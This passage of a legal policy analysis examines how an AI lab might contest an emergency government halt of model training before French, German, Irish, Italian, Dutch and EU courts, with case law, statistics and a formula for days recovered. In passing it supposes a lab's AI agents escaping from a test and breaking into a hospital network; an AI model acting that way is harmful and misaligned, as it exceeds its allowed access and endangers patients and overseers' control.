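Ten months later, in its *Décision du 1er avril 2025* (2025), the Conseil d'État annulled the block. It accepted that the government may shut down an online service in exceptional circumstances even if no statute authorises it. But the shutdown must be indispensable and provisional. The government may order it only if no milder technical measure is immediately available, and only for as long as it takes to find and introduce one. Blocking some of TikTok's features might have been a milder measure. The prime minister had cut off the whole service for as long as the unrest lasted, whether or not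 alternatives existed.

The government's promise to lift the block when the unrest ended helped it in May 2024, but was close to the reason it lost in April 2025. The judge who heard the urgent application regarded such a block as temporary, while the court that decided the main action regarded it as indefinite.

A lab under a similar halt could rely on the 2025 conditions from the first day. It could ask what milder measures the government had looked for and suggest some, such as disabling the model's ability to run code. It would also have the accounts and customer contracts that the campaigners lacked. However, the Conseil d'État based the annulment on freedom of expression and access to information, so the ruling would help a lab with a public chatbot more than one that wanted to resume a training run.

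### Germany

Under German law, unlike EU law, an objection or lawsuit against an order normally suspends it (section 80(1) of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, VwGO). The exceptions would matter more for an emergency halt. The authority can order immediate enforcement if it explains in writing why the public interest requires it. Some statutes rule out suspension altogether, and urgent orders by police officers apply at once.

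An authority that considered a training run dangerous would almost certainly order immediate enforcement. EU law might require it to do so if the order implemented the AI Act. In *Commission v Germany* (1990), the Court of Justice held that Germany had broken EU law by letting winegrowers' objections delay orders to distil surplus table wine.

The lab would then ask the administrative court under section 80(5) to restore the suspensive effect. The judges first estimate who will win the main action. If the order looks unlawful after a quick examination, they suspend it, because the public has no interest in enforcing an unlawful order. If it looks lawful, they usually leave it in force. If they cannot tell, they weigh the consequences for both sides.

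Irreparable damage is not a separate condition, so a lab rich enough to survive a 90-day halt would not be refused interim relief for that reason alone. But it would need a stronger legal case than it would before the EU courts in Luxembourg. If its case were merely arguable, the judges would weigh the consequences, and in a dispute over public safety that usually favours the authority.

The lab can apply for interim relief before it sues, which the General Court does not allow. If the judges need time to read the file, they can issue a stopgap order (*Hängebeschluss*) that keeps things as they are for some days. The code does not mention these orders, but the courts derive them from the constitutional guarantee of effective judicial protection. A lab might use one to stop the police from cutting the power before its model is saved. It would be less likely to get one that let the training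 run continue, since the judges would have to risk the alleged danger before reading the evidence for it.

### Ireland

Irish courts matter because many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin. Until 2026, the test for granting a suspension, which Irish lawyers call a stay, came from *Okunade v Minister for Justice* (2012), a deportation case. The applicant had to show an arguable case, and the judge then chose the course with the least risk of injustice, giving weight to the public interest in carrying out official decisions.

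In *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2025), the High Court of Ireland suspended a regulator's order while TikTok appealed. On 30 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator, fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to stop letting staff in China access European users' data remotely within six months. TikTok appealed on 27 May, and on 5 June a judge granted a temporary stay of the order until a full hearing in October. On 13 November Mr Justice Mulcahy extended the stay until the High Court decided the appeal.

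TikTok filed 24 affidavits and the regulator filed six. TikTok's experts put the lost profit in Europe at $1.7 billion over three years and the extra staff costs elsewhere at $3.1 billion. TikTok said it would have to move thousands of jobs out of China and would not return to full capacity until 2029. This evidence was much stronger than what its parent company, ByteDance, presented in the General Court.

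Mr Justice Mulcahy accepted that TikTok's loss was broadly financial, but he found it nearly impossible to quantify and saw little prospect that TikTok could recover the money if it won. He added that TikTok would also have met the *Zuckerfabrik* conditions.

The privacy rights of TikTok's 159 million monthly users counted against a stay. The judge gave these rights great weight but thought a short stay would put them at limited risk. The regulator had been investigating since September 2021 and had not used the urgency procedure in EU privacy law. It had found that TikTok failed to prove the data was safe in China, not that the data was unsafe. No one contested TikTok's evidence that no Chinese authority had ever asked for the data. In return for the stay, TikTok had to do what it could to have its appeal heard by March 2026, and had to tell its users about the regulator's decision.

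A lab could offer the same kind of evidence as TikTok, but probably could not rely on the rest of TikTok's case. An emergency halt would not follow a four-year investigation, so a judge could not infer from the length of the investigation that a few more months would do little harm.

#### The Supreme Court raises the threshold

In *TikTok Technology Limited & Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*, the regulator appealed directly to the Supreme Court of Ireland against a stay of its order. Five judges dismissed the appeal on 30 April 2026 but made such stays harder to get. They agreed with TikTok that Irish law set the test, because the order was a national measure even though other EU regulators had been consulted. They replaced the *Okunade* threshold for regulatory decisions that affect many people.

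Matheson's *Raising the bar*, a law firm's summary, explains that a company seeking a stay must now almost always show a "strong case", meaning a ground "sufficiently clear and weighty that is likely to succeed at trial". Even then, a court should rarely grant a stay if the company could recover damages, or if a stay would endanger the people the law protects. Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated* reports that Mr Justice Murray, who wrote the leading judgment, regarded unrecoverable compliance costs as "a cost of conducting business in certain sectors of the economy". A company must show significantly more than these costs, such as a clear and substantial disproportion between its own loss and the harm to the public interest. ByrneWallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* (2026) reports that he called these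 stays "wholly exceptional".

An Irish halt meant to protect the public from a dangerous model would almost certainly fall under this test. The lab would have to persuade the judge within weeks that it would probably win. It might do so by showing a simple procedural defect, such as the authority's failure to hear the lab when there was plainly time. A dispute about what the model can do would rarely be clear enough that early to meet the test.

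The Supreme Court did not decide whether TikTok had a strong case, because the High Court had already heard the appeal in March. But it said that if TikTok's case was strong, the High Court would have been justified in granting the stay, since the risk to users was not significant and the impact on TikTok without it would have been "immense".

On 3 June 2026 the High Court rejected most of TikTok's arguments and upheld the findings of infringement. But it cancelled the order to stop the transfers and sent the question back to the regulator, as Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains. The regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why TikTok's newer safeguards made no difference. Without the stay, TikTok would have had to start moving thousands of jobs because of an order the court later cancelled.

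Companies with less at stake are less likely to win a stay. The Irish Times' *X refused stay in Coimisiún na Meán challenge* (2026) reported in March that the High Court had refused to pause an investigation of X by Ireland's media regulator. Judge Cian Ferriter thought X's lawyers had overstated the harm the company would suffer without a stay.

### Italy

In Italy, the court that hears a challenge depends on which authority ordered the halt. Civil courts hear challenges to orders from the data protection authority, the Garante. A judge can suspend such an order for serious and specific reasons after hearing both sides. If there is an imminent danger of serious and irreparable damage, the judge can suspend the order by decree before the hearing, but the suspension lapses unless the judge confirms it at the hearing.

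Challenges to most other authorities go to the regional administrative courts. In cases of extreme gravity and urgency, the president of the court, acting alone, can suspend an order by decree until a panel of judges considers the request some weeks later. In exceptional cases, a company can get this decree before it brings its main action.

#### How ChatGPT came back

OpenAI negotiated the suspension of the Garante's 2023 order against ChatGPT, which the authority's president had issued alone because the matter was urgent. The company offered to talk on 3 April and met the authority by video two days later. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it trained its models on personal data, let people object to that use and correct false information about themselves,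 and ask Italian users their age. ChatGPT returned 29 days after the order.

Negotiation worked quickly because OpenAI could meet most of the conditions with new web pages, forms and settings. If an authority stopped a model because the model's agents had escaped from a test, the lab might need months of research to satisfy the authority.

As part of the settlement, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May 2023. OpenAI's alleged failure to do so became one of the grounds for a €15 million fine in November 2024.

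#### The suspended fine

This time OpenAI sued. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge set a hearing for 19 March 2025 and suspended the fine two days after the hearing, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. Filing the lawsuit had automatically suspended a second information campaign the Garante had ordered.

The suspension is weak evidence of how an Italian judge would treat a halt, because a bank guarantee meant the state lost almost nothing by waiting for its money. If a judge suspended a halt, a guarantee could not protect the public from an accident with the model.

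The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 without examining whether the company had broken privacy law, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes. Under EU privacy law, a company with a single base in the EU answers mainly to that country's regulator. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its EU base in February 2024, so the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland.

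A lab with an Irish company could use the same argument against a lasting privacy ban in Italy, but would then face the stricter Irish test if the Irish regulator took over and imposed its own ban. The argument would be less useful against an emergency ban, because EU privacy law allows any national regulator to take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

### The Netherlands

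A company that receives an order from a Dutch authority first files an objection with that authority. It can then immediately ask a provisional-relief judge, the *voorzieningenrechter*, to suspend the order, without suing first. The judge considers whether the interests at stake require immediate action, forms a provisional view of whether the order is lawful, and weighs both sides' interests. As in Luxembourg, financial loss is not normally enough unless it threatens the company's survival.

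In a serious case the judge can rule within days. The authority cannot appeal, so a lab's win would be fairly secure, though either side can later ask the judge to change the ruling.

If the halt took the form of a general regulation, the lab would normally have to go to a civil judge instead. The state can appeal against that judge's ruling. On 16 February 2021, a judge in The Hague ordered the government to lift its pandemic curfew immediately. The government had relied on a law for emergencies too sudden for parliament to debate, and the judge did not think the curfew was that urgent. The state appealed within hours, and the appeal court suspended her ruling the same evening, so the curfew continued. Parliament passed a new legal basis for it within days, and on 26 February the appeal court overturned the ruling. A lab that argued that a government had used the wrong emergency power could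 likewise win in the first court and still be unable to resume training.

### What judges did about pandemic closures

People challenged a great many pandemic measures in urgent proceedings, including the Dutch curfew. These measures resemble an AI halt in some ways, because governments adopted them quickly, on uncertain science, to prevent deaths. Judges rarely questioned the danger, but they sometimes questioned whether a particular ban made sense.

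In May 2020 France ended its first lockdown and allowed gatherings of up to ten people in public places, but it still banned all religious services except funerals. On 18 May a judge hearing urgent cases at the Conseil d'État found the ban disproportionate because milder rules were possible. The judge gave the government eight days to replace it. Within the week, the government issued a new decree that allowed services with masks and distancing.

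In October 2020 several German states banned hotels from taking guests from areas with many infections unless they had a recent negative test. On 15 October the higher administrative courts in Mannheim and Lüneburg suspended the bans in their states. In the Mannheim case, a family that had booked a holiday and could not realistically get test results in time had challenged the ban. The judges noted that the authorities had not shown that hotels were an important source of infection, while riskier places remained open. But on the same day the higher administrative court in Schleswig refused to suspend a similar ban because it feared an uncontrolled arrival of travellers from the affected areas.

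These courts applied section 47(6) of the VwGO, which covers challenges to state regulations, rather than section 80(5). Even so, three panels of experienced judges disagreed about nearly the same rule on the same day, with the same science before them, so a lab could get a different answer in Munich than in Berlin.

Requests were harder to win when the danger was growing. On 23 December 2020 the Conseil d'État refused to let French theatres and cinemas reopen. The judge accepted that the closure seriously affected artistic freedom and freedom of enterprise, and that the continued presence of the virus alone would not justify it. But the judge left the closure in force because infections were high and threatened to rise further.

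#### The German emergency brake

Statutes are the hardest measures to suspend. In April 2021 the German parliament adopted the "federal emergency brake", which imposed a night-time curfew and other restrictions in districts with more than 100 weekly infections per 100,000 people. Ordinary German courts cannot suspend such a statute, so opponents went straight to the Federal Constitutional Court.

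Germany's Constitutional Court can issue a temporary order under section 32 of its governing law if this is urgently needed to prevent severe disadvantages or for another important reason. Unless the complaint is clearly hopeless, the judges weigh the consequences of a wrong decision either way, much as the General Court does when it balances the interests. The reasons for suspending a statute must be especially serious, because the court would be interfering with parliament's decision before fully examining the statute.

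On 5 May 2021 the court refused to suspend the curfew. The judges considered the constitutional question open. They accepted that people could not get the lost evenings back, but the curfew applied only at night and the law was due to expire on 30 June. If they suspended the curfew and it later proved lawful, the state would have lacked a tool against a deadly disease during a wave of infections. The court upheld the curfew in November 2021, after the law had expired.

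If a national parliament passed a law pausing AI training for three months, a lab challenging it would face much the same reasoning. The pause's short duration would count against the lab's request for interim relief, although the lab could suffer most of the damage in those three months.

### Why some requests succeeded

Nobody appears to have counted how often European courts suspend emergency halts of digital services, and the cases above are too few and too varied to give a success rate. The seriousness of the danger on the day of the ruling seems to explain the outcomes better than any other factor. The New Caledonia judge ruled while people were still rioting, and the theatre and curfew judges ruled during waves of infection. Judges ruled against the French worship ban when infections were declining and the government had already relaxed comparable rules.

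This makes a second request worth planning for. Suppose a French prefect stops a lab's computing cluster in Paris the day after the lab's agents have broken into a hospital network. In the first week, a judge would probably refuse relief under any of these procedures. Five weeks later, the lab may have removed the tool the agents used, an outside tester may have confirmed this, and the prefect may have allowed a competitor with a similar model to continue. The order would then look more like the worship ban. French and German courts can reconsider a refusal when circumstances change, so losing early would not prevent the lab from trying again. But if the first request had denied that there was any danger, losing it might harm the lab's credibility.

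Inconsistent treatment is probably the most persuasive fact a lab could present, because a judge can recognise it without technical knowledge. The Mannheim judges did not need to understand virology to see that places riskier than hotels were open. A lab could compare its halted model with others that the authority had left alone, though this would not help if the authority responded by halting those too.

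Good evidence of loss also helped, but mainly when the public risk was limited. TikTok's 24 affidavits worked in Dublin because the judge thought a short delay would do little harm to users. They would have helped much less in New Caledonia during the riots.

A lab that lost in the national courts could ask the European Court of Human Rights for an interim measure under Rule 39. The court grants these only when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a human right, typically when a state is about to deport someone who may be killed or tortured. A company that would mostly lose money and research time rarely meets this test, and the few exceptions, such as the Georgian broadcaster Rustavi 2 in 2017, have mainly involved press freedom.

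## How many days or weeks a lab could win back

A lab that asks the General Court to suspend a 90-day halt could expect to win back three to four days on average, and probably less than one day if the court treats the case as a matter of public safety. These averages combine many labs that recover nothing with a few that recover months. They depend mainly on how soon judges rule and how often they grant relief.

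### How long the courts have taken

The table's first column of figures counts the days from the contested act, or from the day it took effect, to the request for interim relief. The other times run from that request. A first order is a provisional order made before the full ruling. A dash means that the step does not apply or that no order or judgment is known.

| Case | Act to request | First order | Full interim ruling | Final judgment | Result of the request |
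|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom v Commission (beef) | 58 days | – | 49 days | 23 months | Refused |
| Artegodan v Commission | 21 days | 12 days | 90 days | 32 months | Granted, later cancelled |
| Microsoft v Commission | 93 days | – | 180 days | 39 months | Refused |
| Commission v Poland (forest) | – | 7 days | 123 days | 9 months | Granted |
| RT France v Council | 7 days | – | 22 days | 5 months | Refused |
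| Amazon v Commission | 72 days | 22 days | 83 days | 28 months | Partly granted, then reversed |
| ByteDance v Commission | 72 days | – | 85 days | 8 months | Refused |
| TikTok block in New Caledonia | 2 days | – | 6 days | 10 months | Refused |
| TikTok v Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | 27 days | 9 days | 170 days | 12 months | Granted |
| equensWorldline v ECB | 9 days | 21 days | 83 days | – | Refused |
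| Poland v Council | 9 days | – | 142 days | – | Refused |

Six of these requests came from companies suing in the General Court, and the median time to a full ruling for those six was 84 days. That is longer than the "several weeks or a couple of months" that Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo tell their clients to expect. RT France got its answer in 22 days, but its case concerned a war, which gave the court strong reason to hurry.

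Companies also took very different amounts of time to file. ByteDance took 72 days, but it had time to wait. Chambers' *TikTok's request for suspension of gatekeeper status under Digital Markets Act dismissed* dates its designation as a gatekeeper to 5 September 2023, and its main duties did not apply until the following March. A lab that had to stop work immediately would have to file as quickly as RT France or equensWorldline did.

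#### Poland's challenge to the Mercosur agreement

The most recent ruling in the table is also one of the slowest. In January 2026 the Council authorised the provisional application of a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, and the agreement began to apply on 1 May. On 10 May Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the Council's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court in Case C-460/26 R* (2026), a press release, announced on 29 September, 142 days after Poland's request, that the Vice-President had refused the suspension.

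Poland made three arguments for urgency:

- The decision was so plainly unlawful that leaving it in force would encourage the EU institutions to do the same again.
- Food produced to lower standards could harm people, animals and the environment.
- Cheap imports would reduce farmers' incomes and disrupt agricultural markets.

The Vice-President answered that an unlawful decision does not by itself cause serious and irreparable damage. Mercosur food could already enter the EU before the agreement, it had to meet safety rules similar to those for European food, and the EU could still block dangerous products. Poland had given no specific information on farmers' finances to show that the competition would force them out of business. It had also ignored other influences on farm prices, such as the cost of energy and fertiliser. Because Poland had not shown urgency, the Vice-President did not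 examine the other two tests.

The authority usually makes the health argument in these cases. Here Poland, the applicant, made it and lost for lack of evidence, so a lab that cited its hospital customers in general terms could expect a similar answer. The timing matters even more, because a 90-day halt would have ended 52 days before the ruling, even if it had begun the day Poland filed.

#### Waiting for the final judgment

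If a halt has no end date, the lab has to wait for the final judgment unless it wins interim relief or the authority lifts the halt. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026) put the average length of cases the General Court closed in 2025 at 16.0 months, counting a batch of 404 nearly identical cases as one. A challenge to a halt would probably fall under "other direct actions", which averaged 18.4 months, including cases the judges dismissed early by order. Cases in that category that ended with a full judgment averaged 23.4 months, or about 710 days.

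The expedited procedure can be much faster. ByteDance had its judgment after eight months, while Apple, which the Commission designated in the same month as ByteDance, lost its challenge only in July 2026 (Digital Journal, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*, 2026). But the General Court rarely agrees to expedite a case. Between 2021 and 2025 it granted 11 requests and refused 85.

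A lab that challenged a Council regulation through a national court would have to wait for the Court of Justice to answer the reference. In 2025 this took 16.9 months on average, or 7.4 months in expedited cases, according to the Court's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. A lab therefore could not count on an answer in eleven weeks, the time the Court needed in the foot-and-mouth case. At the 2025 average, even an expedited answer would arrive after a six-month pause had ended. Between 2021 and 2025, the Court granted 15 requests to expedite and refused 159.

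### How often requests succeed

The General Court granted 10 of the 121 requests for interim relief it closed from 2023 to 2025, or about 8%. It dismissed 92, and the other 19 ended without a ruling, for example because the applicant withdrew. The court granted six of 40 requests in 2023 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), three of 42 in 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* for 2024), and one of 39 in 2025.

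| Subject, 2023–2025 | Requests closed | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 17 | 4 |
| Competition | 7 | 2 |
| Public procurement | 23 | 2 |
| Access to documents | 8 | 1 |
| Digital markets and services | 5 | 1 |
| Public health | 21 | 0 |
| All other subjects | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 121 | 10 |

The one successful request in digital markets was apparently Amazon's, and Amazon lost on appeal. The public health figure is the most discouraging for a lab, because a judge would probably treat an emergency halt more like a medicine withdrawal than a dispute over a tender. But 21 requests is a small sample, and judges dismissed 19 of them. If the true success rate were 15%, 19 straight refusals would still happen about one time in twenty.

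An 8% average may also understate a well-prepared lab's chances. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo counted three successes among 54 requests to the two EU courts in 2021, and they note that many applicants fail on procedure alone or because they submit too little evidence. A lab with good lawyers and certified accounts would avoid those mistakes. It would still have to overcome the safety argument, which most of the 121 applicants did not face.

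The Court of Justice's apparently more generous record is weak evidence of a lab's chances. The court granted 8 requests and refused 11 between 2021 and 2025, but the Commission and the member states can sue there directly, while a company normally reaches it only on appeal.

### A formula for the average gain

The average number of days that a lab would recover depends on five values, with all days counted from the start of the halt:

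- H is the length of the halt in days, or the time to the final judgment if the halt has no end date.
- t1 is the day on which the judge rules on an ex parte order, made before the other side replies.
- t2 is the day of the full interim order.
- p1 is the chance that the ex parte order suspends the halt.
- p2 is the chance that the full order suspends it.

If t1 comes before the end of the halt:

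**Expected days recovered = p1 × (min(t2, H) − t1) + p2 × max(0, H − t2)**

The first part covers the period between the ex parte order and the full order. The ex parte order can help the lab only until the full order arrives or the halt ends, and "min" picks the earlier of the two. The second part covers the rest of the halt and is zero if the halt ends before the full order arrives.

Suppose that t1 is 5 days, t2 is 45 days, p1 is 5% and p2 is 10%. In a 90-day halt, the ex parte order could protect the lab for 40 days, and 5% of 40 is 2. The full order could protect it for the remaining 45 days, and 10% of 45 is 4.5. The lab would recover 6.5 days on average. It would recover an average of 1.25 days in a 30-day halt and 34 days in a 365-day halt.

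A judge who grants an ex parte order is probably more likely to grant the full order too. The time won back would then vary more between labs, since the same few would tend to win both orders. The average would stay the same because the two orders cover separate periods.

#### Using the measured values

Past cases suggest that rulings would come later than in the example. If the lab filed on day 7, as RT France did, and the judge took as long as in *Artegodan*, an ex parte order would come 12 days later, on day 19. A full order after the median 84 days would come on day 91. For p2, the average success rate is 8%. The General Court does not publish a count of ex parte orders, so the 5% for p1 remains a guess.

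For a halt based on a serious safety risk, lower chances seem more realistic, so the table uses 1% for the ex parte order and 3% for the full one. These are also guesses, but they are consistent with the 21 public health requests, all of which failed.

| Length of halt | Example values | Average EU request | Safety halt | Lab that wins only the full order | Lab that wins both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
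| 30 days | 1.25 days | 0.6 days | 0.1 days | 0 days | 11 days |
| 90 days | 6.5 days | 3.6 days | 0.7 days | 0 days | 71 days |
| 365 days | 34 days | 25.5 days | 8.9 days | 274 days | 346 days |
| No end date (about 710 days) | 68.5 days | 53 days | 19 days | 619 days | 691 days |

The last two columns use the measured times to show what a successful lab would gain. Under a year-long safety halt, about 97 labs in 100 would gain nothing from the full order, and the other three would each win back about nine months. A lab deciding whether to sue should therefore weigh its legal costs against a small chance of a very large gain. For a company that loses €20 million a day, even the average gain of 8.9 days is worth almost €180 million, far more than its lawyers would charge.

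In a 90-day halt, the full order would come one day too late. The lab could win back time only through the ex parte order, which judges have mostly granted when something irreversible was about to happen within days.

The formula also helps a lab decide how long to spend preparing its application. In a year-long halt, a lab that files a week later loses about half a day on average (8% of seven days is 0.56). If the lab used that week to collect evidence that raised its chance of success from 8% to 10%, it would gain more than five days. In a 30-day halt, the same week would use up most of the period that an ex parte order could cover. A long delay would also make the request look less urgent.

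#### Adding an expedited procedure

An expedited procedure, by contrast, brings forward a judgment that could end the halt permanently. Suppose a lab under an open-ended halt has a 30% chance of winning the main action. If the judgment came on day 250 instead of day 710, the lab would gain 138 days on average. But judges have granted only about 11% of the requests for an expedited procedure that they ruled on, so the expected gain from requesting one is about 16 days, close to the 19 days the lab could expect from interim relief under a safety halt. The lab can request both, so the expedited procedure is worth requesting too.

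### Faster national procedures

A French judge can rule on a référé-liberté within days, and there is normally no separate ex parte order, so the formula needs only t2 and p2. In the New Caledonia case, the applicants filed two days after the block took effect and the judge ruled on day 8. There are no statistics on how often applicants succeed against emergency halts. The table below assumes a 5% chance of success because the applicant must show a manifestly illegal infringement.

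In Germany, a court can issue a stopgap order while it reads the file. All four German values in the table are assumptions: a 5% chance of a stopgap order on day 2, and a 15% chance of a favourable ruling under section 80(5) on day 28. The 15% chance is higher than the one for the General Court because the lab would not have to prove irreparable damage in Germany.

| Procedure | 30-day halt | 90-day halt | 365-day halt |
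|---|---|---|---|
| French 48-hour procedure | 1.1 days | 4.1 days | 17.9 days |
| German stopgap order and full ruling | 1.6 days | 10.6 days | 51.9 days |

If the French judge had met the 48-hour deadline and ruled on day 4, the lab's average gain would rise by only 0.2 days, whatever the length of the halt. Doubling the chance of success to 10% would double the gain. In a 30-day halt, however, the lab needs the French judge to rule quickly, because an ordinary ruling from Luxembourg would come after the halt had ended.

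The German stopgap order accounts for only 1.3 days of each German figure, because it lasts at most until the full ruling. Its main value to a lab is in protecting work already done. An order that gives the lab six hours to save its model recovers almost no training days, but it could prevent the loss of weeks of work.

A second request could win back more time than the first. Suppose the French judge refuses relief on day 8 and the lab applies again after fixing the problem. If the judge rules on the second request on day 43 and it has a 25% chance of success, it adds about 11 days to the average time won back in a 90-day halt, compared with about four from the first request.

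### What would change the estimates

#### A halt that ends before the ruling

If a halt expires while the request is pending, there is nothing left to suspend, and the judge will normally close the request without deciding it. The General Court closed 39 requests in 2025, of which 10 were either withdrawn or had lost their purpose. The court does not give separate figures for the two groups.

The main action may continue after a halt ends, but winning it would recover no time. The General Court annulled the Digital Markets Act designation of Facebook Marketplace in June 2026, a year after the Commission withdrew it, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026). The French judgment on the TikTok block came about ten months after the block ended. A late judgment can still help a lab claim damages. It can also limit what the authority may do next time, as the Conseil d'État's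 conditions for blocking a service do.

#### Renewed halts

An authority might order a 30-day halt and renew it every month for about a year. If the lab had to file a new court request after each renewal, it would recover about 7 days in total over 12 halts, using the values for an average EU request. With a single halt of the same total length, it would recover about 25 days, because the judge would have time to issue a full order.

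The lab can partly avoid this problem. Under Article 86 of the General Court's Rules of Procedure, an applicant can extend its pending action to a new act that replaces or amends the old one. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* for 2025 note that people under EU sanctions sometimes do this instead of bringing a new case. The lab would also have to ask the judge to extend the interim proceedings to the renewal. If the judge agreed, the lab would keep its place in the queue, and its average gain would move back towards 25 days.

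Each renewal would also give the lab a new argument. The authority would have to explain why the danger still existed, and after several months it could no longer say that it lacked time to hear the lab. A judge might reasonably treat the renewals as one long halt, although no EU court has ruled on such a case.

#### Partial suspension

If the judge suspends the halt only in part, the lab should multiply the formula's result by the share of work it could resume. For example, if the lab may use only 40% of its processors, a ten-day suspension recovers the equivalent of four days of training. If the judge restores only the chatbot service, the lab recovers no training time, though it would recover revenue.

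Asking for less can be the better choice because judges are more likely to grant narrow requests. A request to resume 40% of the work with a 20% chance of success gives the same average gain as a request for full suspension of the halt with an 8% chance. If the lab's lawyers think the narrow request has more than a 20% chance, it should be their main request. They can also ask for both, as the United Kingdom did in the beef case.

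#### An appeal

A suspension won in the General Court may not last. Amazon's full order lasted six months before the Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed it. If the same happened to a lab under a year-long halt, the lab would gain 182 days instead of 274.

The chance of a reversal is hard to estimate. The Court of Justice set aside General Court decisions in 15% of the appeals it closed in 2025, according to Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, but most of those appeals had nothing to do with interim relief. The suspensions in the slimming-drug cases, Vanbreda's case and Amazon's case all ended on appeal or soon after related appeals, so a 50% chance of reversal may be more realistic for a controversial suspension. At 50%, the average gain from the full order in a year-long halt falls from about 22 days to 18.

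An appeal by the lab would recover even less. Suppose the General Court refuses relief on day 91, the lab appeals ten days later, and the Vice-President rules six months later. Only about 84 days of a year-long halt would remain. With a 5% chance of success, the appeal would recover about four days on average. It would recover nothing from a 90-day halt, which would end before the General Court ruled.

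#### Time needed to restart

A lab cannot always resume a large training run on the day it wins. It may have to get its processors back from other projects, check that the saved model is intact and find out why some machines no longer work. If this takes ten days, an ex parte order on day 19 of a 30-day halt leaves one day of training. The average gain falls from 0.6 days to 0.05 days, or a little over an hour.

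The lab might also decide not to restart before the full ruling, because the President can cancel an ex parte order at any time, and stopping and restarting a run twice could cost more than waiting. A lab can shorten the restart delay by keeping its processors reserved and its staff available during the halt, but it would have to pay for both. Ten days of preparation make little difference in a year-long halt.

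### Negotiating a way out

A lab may recover more time by agreeing on safeguards with the Commission. Under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can make a lab's commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Nobody appears to have used this provision yet, so the best evidence on timing comes from Italy, where ChatGPT returned 29 days after the privacy regulator's order.

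At that speed, a successful negotiation would save 61 days of a 90-day halt. The average EU court request saves 3.6 days, so negotiation would be the better choice if it had at least a 6% chance of success. Litigation against a safety halt saves less time, so negotiation would then need a chance of just over 1%. With a 50% chance, the lab would recover about 30 days on average.

This comparison favours negotiation too much. A dangerous model would probably take longer to fix than OpenAI's privacy settings. If the work took 80 days, a 50% chance of agreement would save only five days on average. The commitments could also limit the lab for years after the halt would have ended. A promise to run every future test under outside monitoring might slow research by a few per cent permanently, which would reduce the lab's net gain.

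The third problem is that a lab offers its commitments in the structured dialogue, which comes before any request under Article 93. The dialogue is therefore better suited to preventing a restriction or recall than to ending one. If the Commission had first imposed an interim measure under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation, the dialogue would still be possible, because the Commission would not yet have requested a measure under Article 93. After such a request, the Commission could presumably still withdraw it in return for safeguards, but the lab could not rely on Article 93(3) for this.

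A sensible lab would negotiate and prepare its lawsuit at the same time. The deadline for the main action keeps running during talks, and the Commission has more reason to compromise if a judge may soon ask why a milder measure was not enough. The work also overlaps, since an outside tester's report that a dangerous feature no longer works would support both a commitment and a request for suspension. But the lab should be careful about what it concedes in writing, because the Commission could quote an admission of danger when the judge balances the interests.

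For some labs, the best result of a lawsuit would be an informal standstill, where the Commission agrees not to enforce part of the order until the judge rules. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo note that a standstill can be faster than an ex parte order. In the formula, it works like a small t1 with a higher p1. If the Commission agreed on day 10 to let a lab keep serving hospitals, the lab would keep those customers for the 81 days until the expected ruling.

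### What the figures mean for an authority

The EU courts are unlikely to shorten a halt of 30 or even 90 days by much. Even with the example values more favourable to the lab, litigation would shorten a 90-day halt by less than a week on average. An official who believed a model was dangerous would therefore have no good reason to lengthen the halt just to allow for lawsuits.

Given these figures, an authority might be tempted to avoid review by ordering short halts and renewing them. Judges would probably notice this after the second or third renewal, but by then the lab could have lost several months. To give courts real influence over short halts, legislators could require the authority to hear the lab within a few days, or make the halt lapse unless a judge confirmed it by a set date. Speeding up the General Court slightly would not be enough, since a full ruling on day 60 would still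 come after a 30-day halt had ended.

An end date also helps an authority in court, as it did in the German curfew case. It is safer than a promise like the French government's to lift the TikTok block when the unrest ended, which helped the government in the urgent case but not in the main action. An authority could order a 45-day halt, state which tests it will run during it, and promise to lift the halt earlier if the lab meets named conditions.

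Those conditions would also speed up a negotiated exit. If the order said only that the lab must "ensure safety", the two sides could spend weeks discussing what that meant. If it required an outside evaluator to confirm that test computers had no route to the internet, the lab could start work on the first day.

The authority should also separate the activities it wants to stop. An order with distinct parts on training, internal use and public supply lets a judge suspend one and leave the others in force. If a single sentence covers everything, the judge may still be able to divide the order, but would have to work out within weeks which activities are dangerous. Explicit exceptions for saving the model and for essential users such as hospitals would remove two of the lab's best arguments for urgent relief. These exceptions would add little risk if the lab stored the saved model offline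 and the hospitals used only the functions they need.
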